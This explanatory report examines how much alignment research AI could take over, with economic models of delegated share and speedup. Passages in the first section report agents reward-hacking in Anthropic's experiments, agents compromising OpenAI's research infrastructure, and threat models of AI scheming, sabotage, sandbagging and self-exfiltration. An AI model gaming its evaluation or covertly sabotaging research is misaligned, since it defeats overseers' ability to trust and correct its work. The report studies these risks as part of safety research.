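# How much alignment research could be delegated to AI systems, and what evidence bears on it

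## What it means to hand alignment research to AI

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes training methods, tests for bad behaviour such as deception, attempts to read a model's internal workings, and theory about how very capable systems might go wrong. Many people in the field propose that AI systems do a large part of this work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, who criticise the idea in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

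### What alignment researchers do

*What is it like doing AI safety work?* collects interviews with ten safety researchers from around 2022, before AI agents were of much use in research. Ethan Perez's projects began with about a month of reading and talking to decide what to do, followed by one to six months of coding and running experiments, and a last month for the final experiments and the paper. On a day of experimental work, Alex Turner coded for about six hours, read for one and spent another one or two in conversation. John Wentworth, a theorist, could spend a whole day at a whiteboard on a single problem, and he estimated that he was two to five times as productive at this when a colleague stood by asking for examples and clarifications. Ramana Kumar, at DeepMind, spent about half his time in meetings, reading groups and discussions of priorities. The ten were not a random sample,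 but their mix of work is typical enough, with a lot of programming, reading and writing, and less time spent deciding what is worth doing.

The parts of alignment research differ in how precisely one person can explain them to another. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives examples. Running a standard set of tests on a new model needs little explanation. Designing a new test for sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, leaves more open. Defining "deceptive alignment" exactly enough that someone could write a test for it and trust the test is harder still, and Africa considers it hardest to judge which lines of research the field should pursue. Jan Leike, then joint head of alignment work at OpenAI, made a simpler distinction in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He expected the wider industry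 to automate ordinary machine-learning engineering anyway, but thought alignment researchers would have to work out for themselves how to automate the choice of experiments and directions.

Research teams already delegate work to people. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* describes an effective researcher as someone who can stay on track with an hour's meeting a week and a few chat messages, and who asks for help quickly when unsure of the next step. An AI system would have to do roughly the same before a senior researcher could leave a project with it.

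### AI research agents, and two ways they can go wrong

An AI research agent is a language model with software that lets it act. It writes and runs code, reads the output and chooses a next step without a person typing each request. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a setup in which nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 each had a sandbox (a closed-off workspace on a computer), a shared forum, storage for code, and access to a server that returned a score for every idea submitted. Each copy got a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point, and the agents then proposed ideas, ran experiments and analysed results on their own. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, Claude repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it and tested the result, while a second AI system read every method before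 it ran.

A common measure of how much an agent can take on is its time horizon. An agent with a horizon of eight hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, though the agent itself may need far less time, or more. METR, which evaluates AI models, devised the measure. In March 2026 Africa estimated that the best systems had a horizon of about 14.5 hours, doubling roughly every 129 days, though a colleague of his thought 14.5 hours was too high.

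A long time horizon on METR's tasks is not enough to show that an AI system can do a researcher's job. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) points out that these tasks leave out much of the messiness of real research, such as coordinating five projects at once in a million-line codebase with no clear criterion for success.

Agents also cheat by reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. Anthropic's nine agents had to find ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a task of predicting whether a piece of code was right, an agent ran the code against some tests to get the answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. In the August experiment,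 a monitoring model found attempts at cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 percent. That count depends on the agents' habit of writing out their misbehaviour in their reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

Scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal, is different from reward hacking and worse. An agent can hack a reward without having any aim beyond the score, whereas a scheming agent would behave well when that served its purpose. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, says a scheming researcher might sabotage the research, hold back good work (sandbagging), manipulate the people around it, or copy itself out of its developer's control. Reward hacking is well documented, but there is little evidence of sabotage. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether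 four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. The finding covers models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, that the laboratories have since replaced with more capable ones.

### Why anyone would delegate it

By a rough count, 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and only some of them worked on alignment. Leike complained in 2022 that his colleagues had many more promising projects than people to carry them out. If AI could do the work, a laboratory could make more progress on alignment by buying computing power, whereas it cannot easily do so by hiring.

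The more pressing reason is that AI also speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which better systems help to build better ones. If that loop runs fast while safety work waits on "slow, scarce humans", he expects disaster, unless the safety problem needs little labour or developers hold back. The laboratories now describe using AI to help build better AI as their ordinary practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can take on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would occupy an experienced researcher for several days. OpenAI added that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher, and that it could not assume that alignment would keep pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported for Fortune that the same weekend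 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

One worry is that companies will assign most of their AI workers to capabilities, as they do their human ones. Leike gave a partial answer in 2023, when he told Filan that the capabilities community was already much larger, so the smaller alignment field would gain more if automation helped both equally. That holds if "equally" means that each field gets the same number of extra workers. But if a company divides its computing power between the fields in the same proportions as its staff, both speed up together and alignment does not catch up. How much alignment gains therefore depends partly on budgets, and Carlsmith lists too little investment of compute, staff and money among the ways the plan could fail.

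### How the proposal developed

In 2022, Leike gave the idea its usual name, the "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". He thought people needed only to build one AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning the next, rather than solve alignment for all future systems. Such a system would not have to be cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. He also thought it was easier to recognise a good alignment idea than to have one, so people could get a hundred ideas from a model, or a million, and keep the best. Much of his argument depends on that last premise. He conceded one drawback, that a system good at alignment research would probably be close in design to one that accelerates AI research in general.

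A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team had a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured and a deadline of four years. It planned to train the system with other AI models helping to judge its work, then search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. As a last test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. Leike expected the first automated researcher to work on aligning its own next version, which would do the same in turn, rather than tackle superintelligence directly.

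Leike told Filan that to get a lot of work out of the system, one would want it to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks. He also hoped to keep it safe by giving it only small, self-contained tasks, so that it never needed long-run goals. Filan saw a tension, since working out what an aligned AI requires is a large part of the difficulty, and even "decide what to do next" requires understanding the whole project. Leike replied that the instructions could include the wider goal, and a person could judge whether each suggested direction looked good. This keeps the system's goals short-term, but the approach depends heavily on the person's judgement. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

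Carlsmith, a philosopher, gave the proposal its fullest analysis in 2025. He defined an alignment MVP more strictly than Leike had, as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. From here on, "alignment MVP" has that stricter sense. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could therefore build the MVP too, and would then have its help with the rest. They might also be able to build the MVP even if they could not build the superintelligence unaided. He believes the MvP is much easier to build, but grants that others dispute this.

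In his account, getting there depends on being able to evaluate the research, preventing scheming or getting good work out of AI systems despite it, and having enough time and resources. He also distinguishes the alignment MVP from what he calls hand-off, the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. An AI system could match the best human researchers while people still checked its work.

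### Three levels of automation

"Automating alignment research" can mean anything from better autocomplete to the end of the profession. McKenzie, who gathered alignment researchers' views on the subject in 2022, separated three levels, in order of decreasing human involvement:

- Level 1: AI helps people work faster, for instance by brainstorming, completing code or summarising papers.
- Level 2: AI produces original contributions, such as an insight into how intelligence works, a problem that everyone had overlooked, or a whole proposal for alignment.
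- Level 3: AI builds aligned successors. People entrust an aligned system with building the next one, and it does all the alignment research that this requires.

In 2022 the field was firmly at Level 1, and the researchers McKenzie spoke to disagreed about whether Level 2 would arrive before AI became dangerous. The Anthropic agents of 2026 devised and tested their own methods, but they belong at the low end of Level 2 because people chose the problem and the measure of success. Anthropic says the result does not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists. In one task in the August experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on alignment failures in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. People still picked the failures and the benchmarks and decided what to do with the result, so the task only resembles Level 3. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*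 describes something broader than Level 3, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing aligned successors, manage outside risks, and make the strategic decisions.

The levels describe what kind of contribution AI makes, and a share describes how much, so a large share doesn't imply a high level. If an AI system writes all of a team's code and drafts all its papers, but every idea still comes from a person, the team might have delegated most of its hours while staying at Level 1.

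### The question, and what it leaves out

How much alignment research could non-dangerous AI do? An AI system is non-dangerous here if it could not, or very probably would not, cause a catastrophe while doing the research it is given.

"Could not" is a matter of ability. In *AI for AI safety*, an earlier essay in his series, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can radically improve safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. He is unsure whether such a period will occur or would last. Countermeasures matter because the same model may be harmless in a well-secured laboratory and dangerous in a careless one. Leike proposed measuring how good a model is at lying coherently or stealing a copy of itself, and comparing that with how good it is at helping. "Would not" is a matter of the system's dispositions, and establishing those is itself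 an alignment problem, though a smaller one than aligning a superintelligence.

Both conditions have become harder to take for granted. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it moved a new model, Astra, into more secure research environments because preliminary evidence suggested that the model's hacking abilities might be critical.

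Half and nine tenths are useful shares to consider because they would affect the field very differently. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* starts from the simplest case. If AI did half the tasks instantly, people would still need their usual time for the other half, so the work could go at most twice as fast. If AI did nine tenths, it could go up to ten times as fast. Technical AI safety doubled its staff between 2022 and 2025, so automating half the work would help, at best, about as much as three years of hiring. No plausible amount of hiring would produce a tenfold gain. At nine tenths, people would also spend most of their time on work that AI could not do or could not be trusted with. Any such estimate must specify what is being measured, since half the hours, half the tasks and half the value of the output are different amounts of work.

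Carlsmith expects that any system able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as top experts, so somebody would probably have had good enough AI for some period before a disaster. On this view, AI will eventually be able to do the research, but people may not be able to get it to do so safely.

Delegating a large share of alignment research to AI would not mean that alignment had been solved. A laboratory could delegate nine tenths of the work and still run out of time, or the remaining tenth could contain the most important problem. The laboratory could also be wrong about what it had achieved. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents with no intention of sabotage could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, and that a developer might release a misaligned system because of them.

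## What "50 percent" and "90 percent" could measure

Someone who says that AI does half of a team's alignment research could mean any of four things:

- AI does work that would have taken people half of their hours.
- AI does half of the distinct tasks, whatever their length.
- AI does half of all the work the team now gets through, including work that nobody would have done by hand.
- AI contributes half of the value of the results.

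For the same team in the same week, these percentages can be far apart.

### A 100-hour project

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a language model less sycophantic. Without AI, the project takes 100 hours. The split of hours below is invented, but coding takes the most time, as it does in much real alignment research.

| Part of the project | Hours without AI |
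|---|---|
| Reading earlier work | 15 |
| Choosing the question | 5 |
| Coding | 35 |
| Running experiments | 15 |
| Analysing the data | 10 |
| Judging what the result means | 5 |
| Writing the paper | 15 |

Analysis here means calculating how much the method lowered the model's sycophancy score. Judging the result means deciding whether the model now flatters people less or has only learned to recognise the test.

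Now an AI agent takes over the coding and the running of experiments, and the researcher does everything else. Measured in hours, AI does 50 percent of the project. Measured in tasks, it does two out of seven, or 29 percent. Because experiments now take little effort, the researcher also asks for many extra ones. These would have taken a person 400 hours, and nobody would have run them by hand. AI has then done 450 of 500 hours' worth of work, or 90 percent, although the researcher has still handed over only coding and experiments. None of these figures measures how much of the value came from AI.

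### Tasks and hours

A count of tasks depends on how finely someone divides the work. If the researcher lists coding as five tasks (preparing data, writing the training script, writing the test, debugging and plotting), AI does six of the eleven tasks, and its share rises from 29 to 55 percent even though the work is the same. METR (2026) notes that economics has no standard way to divide time into tasks. Epoch AI, which listed more than sixty tasks in AI research, split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, and accepts that others could reasonably divide the work differently.

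The share also depends on what counts as AI doing a task. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Counting every task rated 2 or more would give a much larger share than counting only those rated 4 or 5.

A simple count also gives long and short tasks the same weight. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of massage therapists. By an earlier and widely used method, language models could help with 44 percent of their tasks, including planning treatments, keeping records and referring clients, but those tasks take up only about 16 percent of their working time. For the occupations most exposed to AI, weighting by time raises the share instead, because analysis,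 research and writing take a lot of time. The sycophancy project resembles those occupations, with two of its seven tasks taking half the hours.

Data on how long tasks take are harder to find than lists of tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the American government's O*NET database, which records how often workers do each task but not how long it takes them. They therefore asked language models which of two tasks takes longer, then solved for durations that fitted the rankings and added up to a working day. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that tracks how AI researchers divide their time.

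### Work that nobody would have done by hand

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average they reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work, and they estimated that 27 percent of this Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise (Anthropic, 2025). If both percentages are in the same unit, about 16 percent of all the work was new, and Claude took part in about 51 percent of the work that people would have done anyway. The unit is uncertain because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked about a percentage of "your work" without specifying hours or tasks. It also offered answers in bands 20 points wide. The 59 percent includes work that Claude only helped with, and more than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

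METR gives an example of how new work changes the calculation. An engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. The engineer still splits the day equally and still finishes four documents, but now finishes four pull requests instead of four fifths of one. Measured by the time each task took before AI, pull requests made up half of the old day's work and make up 83 percent of the new day's (20 hours out of 24).

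METR calculates three kinds of uplift for this engineer. The old day's tasks would go 1.67 times as fast with AI, and the new day's tasks would take three times as long without it. The value of a day's output rises by a factor of 2.24, if value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. This order holds generally under some simplifying assumptions, including that people divide their time to get the most value and judge correctly how much AI helps with each task: uplift on old tasks is at most the uplift in value, which is at most the uplift on new tasks. People often misjudge how much AI helps, and METR warns that the order could then reverse.

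The overstatement is worst for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the example of one of its authors, who started building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one at the first attempt, cutting months of work to minutes. He had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps were worth little to him compared with the months of work they used to take. The paper shows that for such tasks, the time apparently saved can exceed the true gain by an arbitrarily large factor.

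By the same reasoning, the 400 hours of extra experiments in the sycophancy project were worth less per hour than the work the researcher used to do instead. Alignment has more promising projects than people to carry them out, so an experiment that researchers had no time for can still be well worth running. However, a laboratory could raise AI's share of all work now done from 50 to 90 percent just by ordering more experiments, and learn very little from them.

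### Dividing the value

Value is what people care about most, but it cannot be divided cleanly when both contributions are necessary. The economist John Stuart Mill made this point about labour and nature in *The Principles of Political Economy*. He thought it meaningless to ask how much of a product each of them makes, just as one cannot say which blade of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to thirty. If a project's value is the quality of its question multiplied by the quality of its execution, a worthless question makes the project worthless however well AI carries it out, and so does worthless execution of a good question.

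One can still ask how much output would be lost without AI or without the people. In 100 hours of her own time, the researcher can complete two projects with AI (ignoring the time she spends checking its work) and one without it, so removing AI would halve her output. Removing the researcher would eliminate all of it if AI cannot choose a worthwhile question or judge the answer. These losses add up to 150 percent, so neither is a share in the ordinary sense.

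The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, converts such losses into shares that add up to 100 percent. It credits each party with what it adds on joining, averaged over the possible orders of joining. AI adds nothing if it joins first and one project if it joins second, so it averages half a project out of two, or 25 percent. The researcher gets the other 75 percent. This is a reasonable convention for dividing credit, but a laboratory would be mistaken to plan its staffing around the 25 percent, because switching the AI off would halve its output.

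The losses also depend on details that a single percentage leaves out. If the researcher does her most promising project first, the second project is worth less, and so is the AI that made it possible. The losses also depend on whether she loses AI for a week or a year, and whether she can fall back on last year's model. In a July post, METR (2026) describes comparing researchers' productivity with and without AI as the ideal, but says it is very difficult to do accurately.

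### Three hard cases

Each row of this table describes a different role for AI in the sycophancy project. In the second row, AI does the coding and runs 1,000 experiments where the researcher would have run 15, at an hour each, but only one of the 1,000 matters.

| What AI does | Share of hours without AI | Share of tasks | Share of all work now done |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the coding | 35% | 14% | 35% |
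| The coding and 1,000 experiments | 50% | 29% | 95% |
| Everything except choosing the question | 95% | 86% | 95% |

Coding is only about a third of the work in this project, so "AI writes nearly all our code" would not mean that AI does nearly all the work. Lines of code are an even worse measure. If AI writes 95 percent of the lines, and the rest are difficult ones that always took ten hours, it has taken over only 25 hours of the project. Counting pull requests doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who uses Claude for ten pull requests in a day, nine of them minor documentation updates and one a critical infrastructure change.

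With the 1,000 experiments, AI's contribution depends on whether the researcher would have found the important one anyway. If it would have been among her fifteen, the other runs added little. If nobody would have thought of trying it, the discovery depended on running a great many experiments, including the 999 that failed. In that case 50 percent is too low in one sense, since people would have needed 1,085 hours to get the same result, and AI did 95 percent of that work. Cunningham and Whitfill allow for both baselines, the value people achieved before AI and the value they achieve with it. They prove that the two give the same uplift if doubling the amount of every task doubles the value. Research seldom works like that, since running every experiment twice does not produce two discoveries.

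When the researcher supplies only the question, AI again does 95 percent of all work now done, but she puts in five hours instead of fifty. How much those five hours matter depends on how good a question AI would have chosen without her. A person who supplies the question may also be supplying the measure of success. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) says that designing this measure is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. He nevertheless groups it with conceptual work, partly because he can easily imagine AI automating the rest of empirical research without it. Anthropic's nine agents, for example, had a server that scored their ideas, so people had already designed the measure.

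In practice, people rarely delegate a question to AI without staying involved. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists typically brought their own specific research questions and asked AI to refine or evaluate them, though they often asked it to suggest broader directions. They followed up on about a third of their requests to clarify, check or revise the output.

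### The default reading

From here on, "delegated share" means the share of pre-AI human hours unless another unit is given. To calculate it, take the research that people would have done without AI, and let h be the hours that each part would have taken them and a the fraction of that part that AI now does to the same standard. Then

delegated share = (a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …) / (h₁ + h₂ + …).

In the sycophancy project, AI reaches 50 percent by writing the code and running the experiments. To reach 90 percent, it must do everything except choose the question and judge what the result means.

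The advantage of this reading is that the list of work stays fixed, so nobody can raise the share by ordering more experiments or splitting one task into five. Of the four readings, it also has the most direct connection to how much faster research could go. The hours must be those from before AI, because once AI does all the coding, the researcher spends no time on it, and a survey of her present working hours would give it no weight. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) likewise distinguishes time shares measured before people adopt AI from those measured afterwards. Agents' running time can't substitute for these hours, since OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures how long the software ran, and people might have needed far more or less time for the same work.

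The reading has serious gaps. It gives five hours of choosing a question the same weight as five hours of debugging, and ignores the years of experience that may inform the choice. It also leaves out discoveries that people could not have made by hand in a reasonable time, and the hours people spend instructing AI and checking its work. If instructing and checking take ten hours, the researcher works for 60 hours instead of 50, but the delegated share is still 50 percent. Chan and colleagues expect that people may shift towards this kind of work, verifying that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. They recommend using several measures together because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

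The baseline will also become harder to establish. Few researchers at the leading laboratories still work without AI, so they increasingly have to estimate the pre-AI hours for new projects that nobody has tried without it.

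## How a delegated share changes the pace of research

A delegated share is measured in hours, but a laboratory mostly cares about how soon it gets results. To estimate how delegation affects that, it needs to know how fast AI does its part and what else the research has to wait for.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI. AI takes over a share p of the hours and does that part s times as fast as people would. People do the rest, 1 − p, at their usual speed. The project now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so

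speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

This formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967) is about machines that divide a calculation among many processors. Adding processors does not speed up the steps that must run one after another. Likewise, however large s becomes, research speeds up by at most a factor of 1/(1 − p).

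Coding and experiments take 50 hours of the 100-hour sycophancy project. If AI does them ten times as fast as a person, they take five hours and the project takes 55. If AI does everything except choose the question and judge the result at the same speed, 90 hours of work take nine and the project takes 19.

| Delegated share | Speedup if AI is ten times as fast | Speedup if AI is instantaneous |
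|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Delegating more work to AI speeds up research most when the delegated share is already high, because little human work remains. If a project takes 100 hours of work and the AI does its share instantly, a researcher who works 1,000 hours finishes 20 projects at a share of 50 percent, 50 at 80 percent and 100 at 90 percent. If she then delegates half of her remaining ten hours per project, she finishes 200. Small errors in measuring the share therefore matter far more when the share is high. If the true share is 45 percent instead of 50, the greatest possible speedup falls from 2 to 1.8, but if it is 85 percent instead of 90, the speedup falls from 10 to 6.7. Hours spent checking the AI's work reduce the speedup in the same way, because they add to the work people do.

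The middle column assumes that the researcher waits while AI works. If she has several projects under way, she can think about one while agents work on another, so only her own hours limit her output. At a share of 90 percent, an AI only ten times as fast would let her finish ten times as many projects in a year, though each would still take 19 hours from start to finish.

Leike hoped for much more than a tenfold gain. He told Filan that his target of automating 99 or 99.9 percent of tasks would mean 10, 100 or 1,000 times the research output, and he spoke of automated researchers doing "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". A thousand years of work in a week is 52,000 times the normal pace. In *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, McAleese used Amdahl's law to calculate that AI would have to do about 99.998 percent of the work to reach that pace. He thought it more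 realistic to imagine AI writing papers that would each take a person 100 hours, with a researcher spending one hour reading and judging each paper. That would be 100 times as fast, or about two years of research a week.

McAleese makes the comparison with one person working alone. If Leike meant person-years, a team of 100 already does almost two of them a week and would have to become 520 times as fast, which would require delegating 99.8 percent of its work. That share is within the range Leike gave Filan, but it would leave people with less than five minutes of work for every 40 hours they used to do.

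Anthropic has run into a milder form of the problem. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that human code review became a bottleneck once AI was producing more code, and that employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### When one kind of work can replace another

Researchers can sometimes make up for doing less of one task by doing more of another. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each task. If experiments are easy to run, a researcher can try twenty versions of a training method instead of spending an afternoon working out which is the most promising. But however many experiments she runs on sycophancy, she can't use them to work out whether she should be studying sycophancy at all.

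Economists describe this kind of flexibility with a production function, a formula that gives the output produced by any combination of inputs. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies two of them to AI research. The simpler one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, C is the quantity of code, O is the quantity of everything else a researcher produces, and ^ marks a power. The exponent β is the fraction of working time that coding took before AI. If β is one half, output is the square root of the product of C and O, the same rule that METR used to value the engineer's documents and pull requests. Each doubling of the code then raises output by 41 percent. Output can grow without limit, but increasing it tenfold through code alone requires 100 times the code.

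The constant-elasticity function, usually abbreviated to CES, is more general:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The new term, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is zero, extra code is useless without more of the other work, like left shoes without right shoes in Kwa's comparison. When σ is well above one, code can readily replace other work, much as margarine can replace butter. When σ equals one, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

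Suppose AI makes coding g times as fast per hour, and researchers then divide their time to get the most output. Kwa shows that their uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

If σ is zero, this becomes 1/((1−β) + β/g), which is Amdahl's law with different letters. Amdahl's law is therefore the most pessimistic member of a family. The same formula works for any delegated part of research, with the delegated share in place of β:

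| Elasticity σ | Half delegated, ten times as fast | Half delegated, no limit on speed | Nine tenths delegated, ten times as fast | Nine tenths delegated, no limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 1.8 | 2 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 6.8 | 100 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | no ceiling | 7.9 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 5.5 | no ceiling | 9.1 | no ceiling |

If AI is ten times as fast, the choice of σ changes the result threefold when half the work is delegated, but less than twofold when nine tenths is delegated. A laboratory that has delegated half its hours could therefore see anything from a modest gain to a large one, depending on whether its researchers can substitute quick experiments for hard thinking.

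### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa used these functions to interpret a figure from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor to the company's codebase merged (added to the shared codebase) eight times as much finished code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged as of May. It calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

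Kwa first treats a line of code from 2026 as equal in value to an older one, so C has risen eightfold. He then assumes that coding was half the job before AI, roughly the median answer from people he asked, and that AI gives no help with the other half. Under Cobb-Douglas, researchers keep dividing their time as before, so O stays the same and output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The uplift depends little on σ. If σ is 0.5, researchers move time away from coding because other work is holding them back. To produce eight times the code, they would then need AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive. The time freed for other work brings the uplift to 2.75. If σ is 2, they spend 83 percent of their time coding, so an hourly speedup of 4.8 is enough, and the uplift is 2.91. The effect of σ is this small partly because the eightfold increase in code happens to be close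 to e², or about 7.4, where the effect nearly vanishes. It would be larger for a thirtyfold increase, for example.

The same reasoning counts against a strict version of Amdahl's law. If coding was half the job and extra code were useless without more of everything else, sensible researchers would at most have doubled their code. An eightfold increase fits the strict version only if much of the new code is padding or people are writing code they don't need.

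Kwa discusses both possibilities as caveats. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the true increase is about 4.4 times. In a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, this correction lowers the uplift from 2.33 to 2.66 down to 1.84 to 2.08. Some of the code may also be barely useful. At METR, people have used AI to build a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time well, but some may write more code because AI has made it fun.

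Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below two, and his central estimate is about 2.5. In a comment that Kwa includes, his colleague Nate Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush says, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, the square root of which is 1.6. Rush is also less sure than Kwa that the figure covers the right group of people.

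Rush's objection is strong, because the result depends much more on the amount of useful code than on σ, and Anthropic has not published the data that would settle it. The result is just as sensitive to the share of time spent coding. The uplift is 2.1 for the sycophancy project, where coding takes 35 percent of the time, and would be only 1.2 for a theorist who spends a tenth of her time coding. Kwa's estimate covers Anthropic's contributors in general, so applying it to alignment researchers requires knowing how they spend their time. It could also be too low, since AI helps with more than code. If AI made the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

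### The limit set by computing power

The calculations so far count only people's work. An experiment on a large model also needs computing power, and if AI agents design ten times as many experiments, those experiments may have to wait for the same chips.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, suggests that progress on AI algorithms is roughly proportional to

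labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labour means how fast the researchers effectively work and compute means the computing power available for experiments. If labour rises tenfold and compute stays the same, progress goes 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. Amdahl's ceiling of 2 for a delegated share of one half becomes 1.5, and the ceiling of 10 for nine tenths becomes 3.5. By the same formula, Kwa's 2.83 times the researcher output gives 1.77 times the progress. Kwa uses this to explain why Anthropic could describe its acceleration in April as "well short of" a doubling, although 1.77 is not very far short.

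The exponents are a judgement, and Greenblatt also finds 0.7 and 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible, which would turn a tenfold gain in labour into a speedup of 5 or 2. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a company divides its research spending efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals its exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one third, ten times the labour would give 2.2 times the progress, which is near the lower end of Greenblatt's range.

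Cobb-Douglas may itself be too optimistic, because it lets labour replace compute without limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an argument from Epoch AI that uses other industries as a guide. In American manufacturing, for example, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. With that elasticity and Greenblatt's weights, progress would be 2.7 times as fast with ten times the labour, and at most 6.4 times as fast with unlimited labour.

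Direct evidence from AI companies is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek adjusted their ratio of compute to staff as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. When they measured raw compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When they measured the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, so extra labour would achieve nothing without more such experiments. The results differed because computing power had become cheaper, while experiments of that size had become more expensive as models grew. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu assumed throughout that research used a third as much compute as training. A year later, Cunningham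 and colleagues still call the question inconclusive. In a July note on their paper, METR (2026) says the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming.

These estimates concern AI research in general, and alignment research varies much more in its need for compute. Proving a theorem about deceptive behaviour takes almost none, while testing a new training method on a frontier model takes a lot. If a team's output were proportional to labour^0.9 × compute^0.1, ten times the labour would yield almost eight times the progress. A laboratory can also give its alignment researchers more chips. Compute for AI as a whole is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's exponents, one year of that growth would make research 1.6 times as fast with no increase in labour.

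### Faster researchers and more researchers

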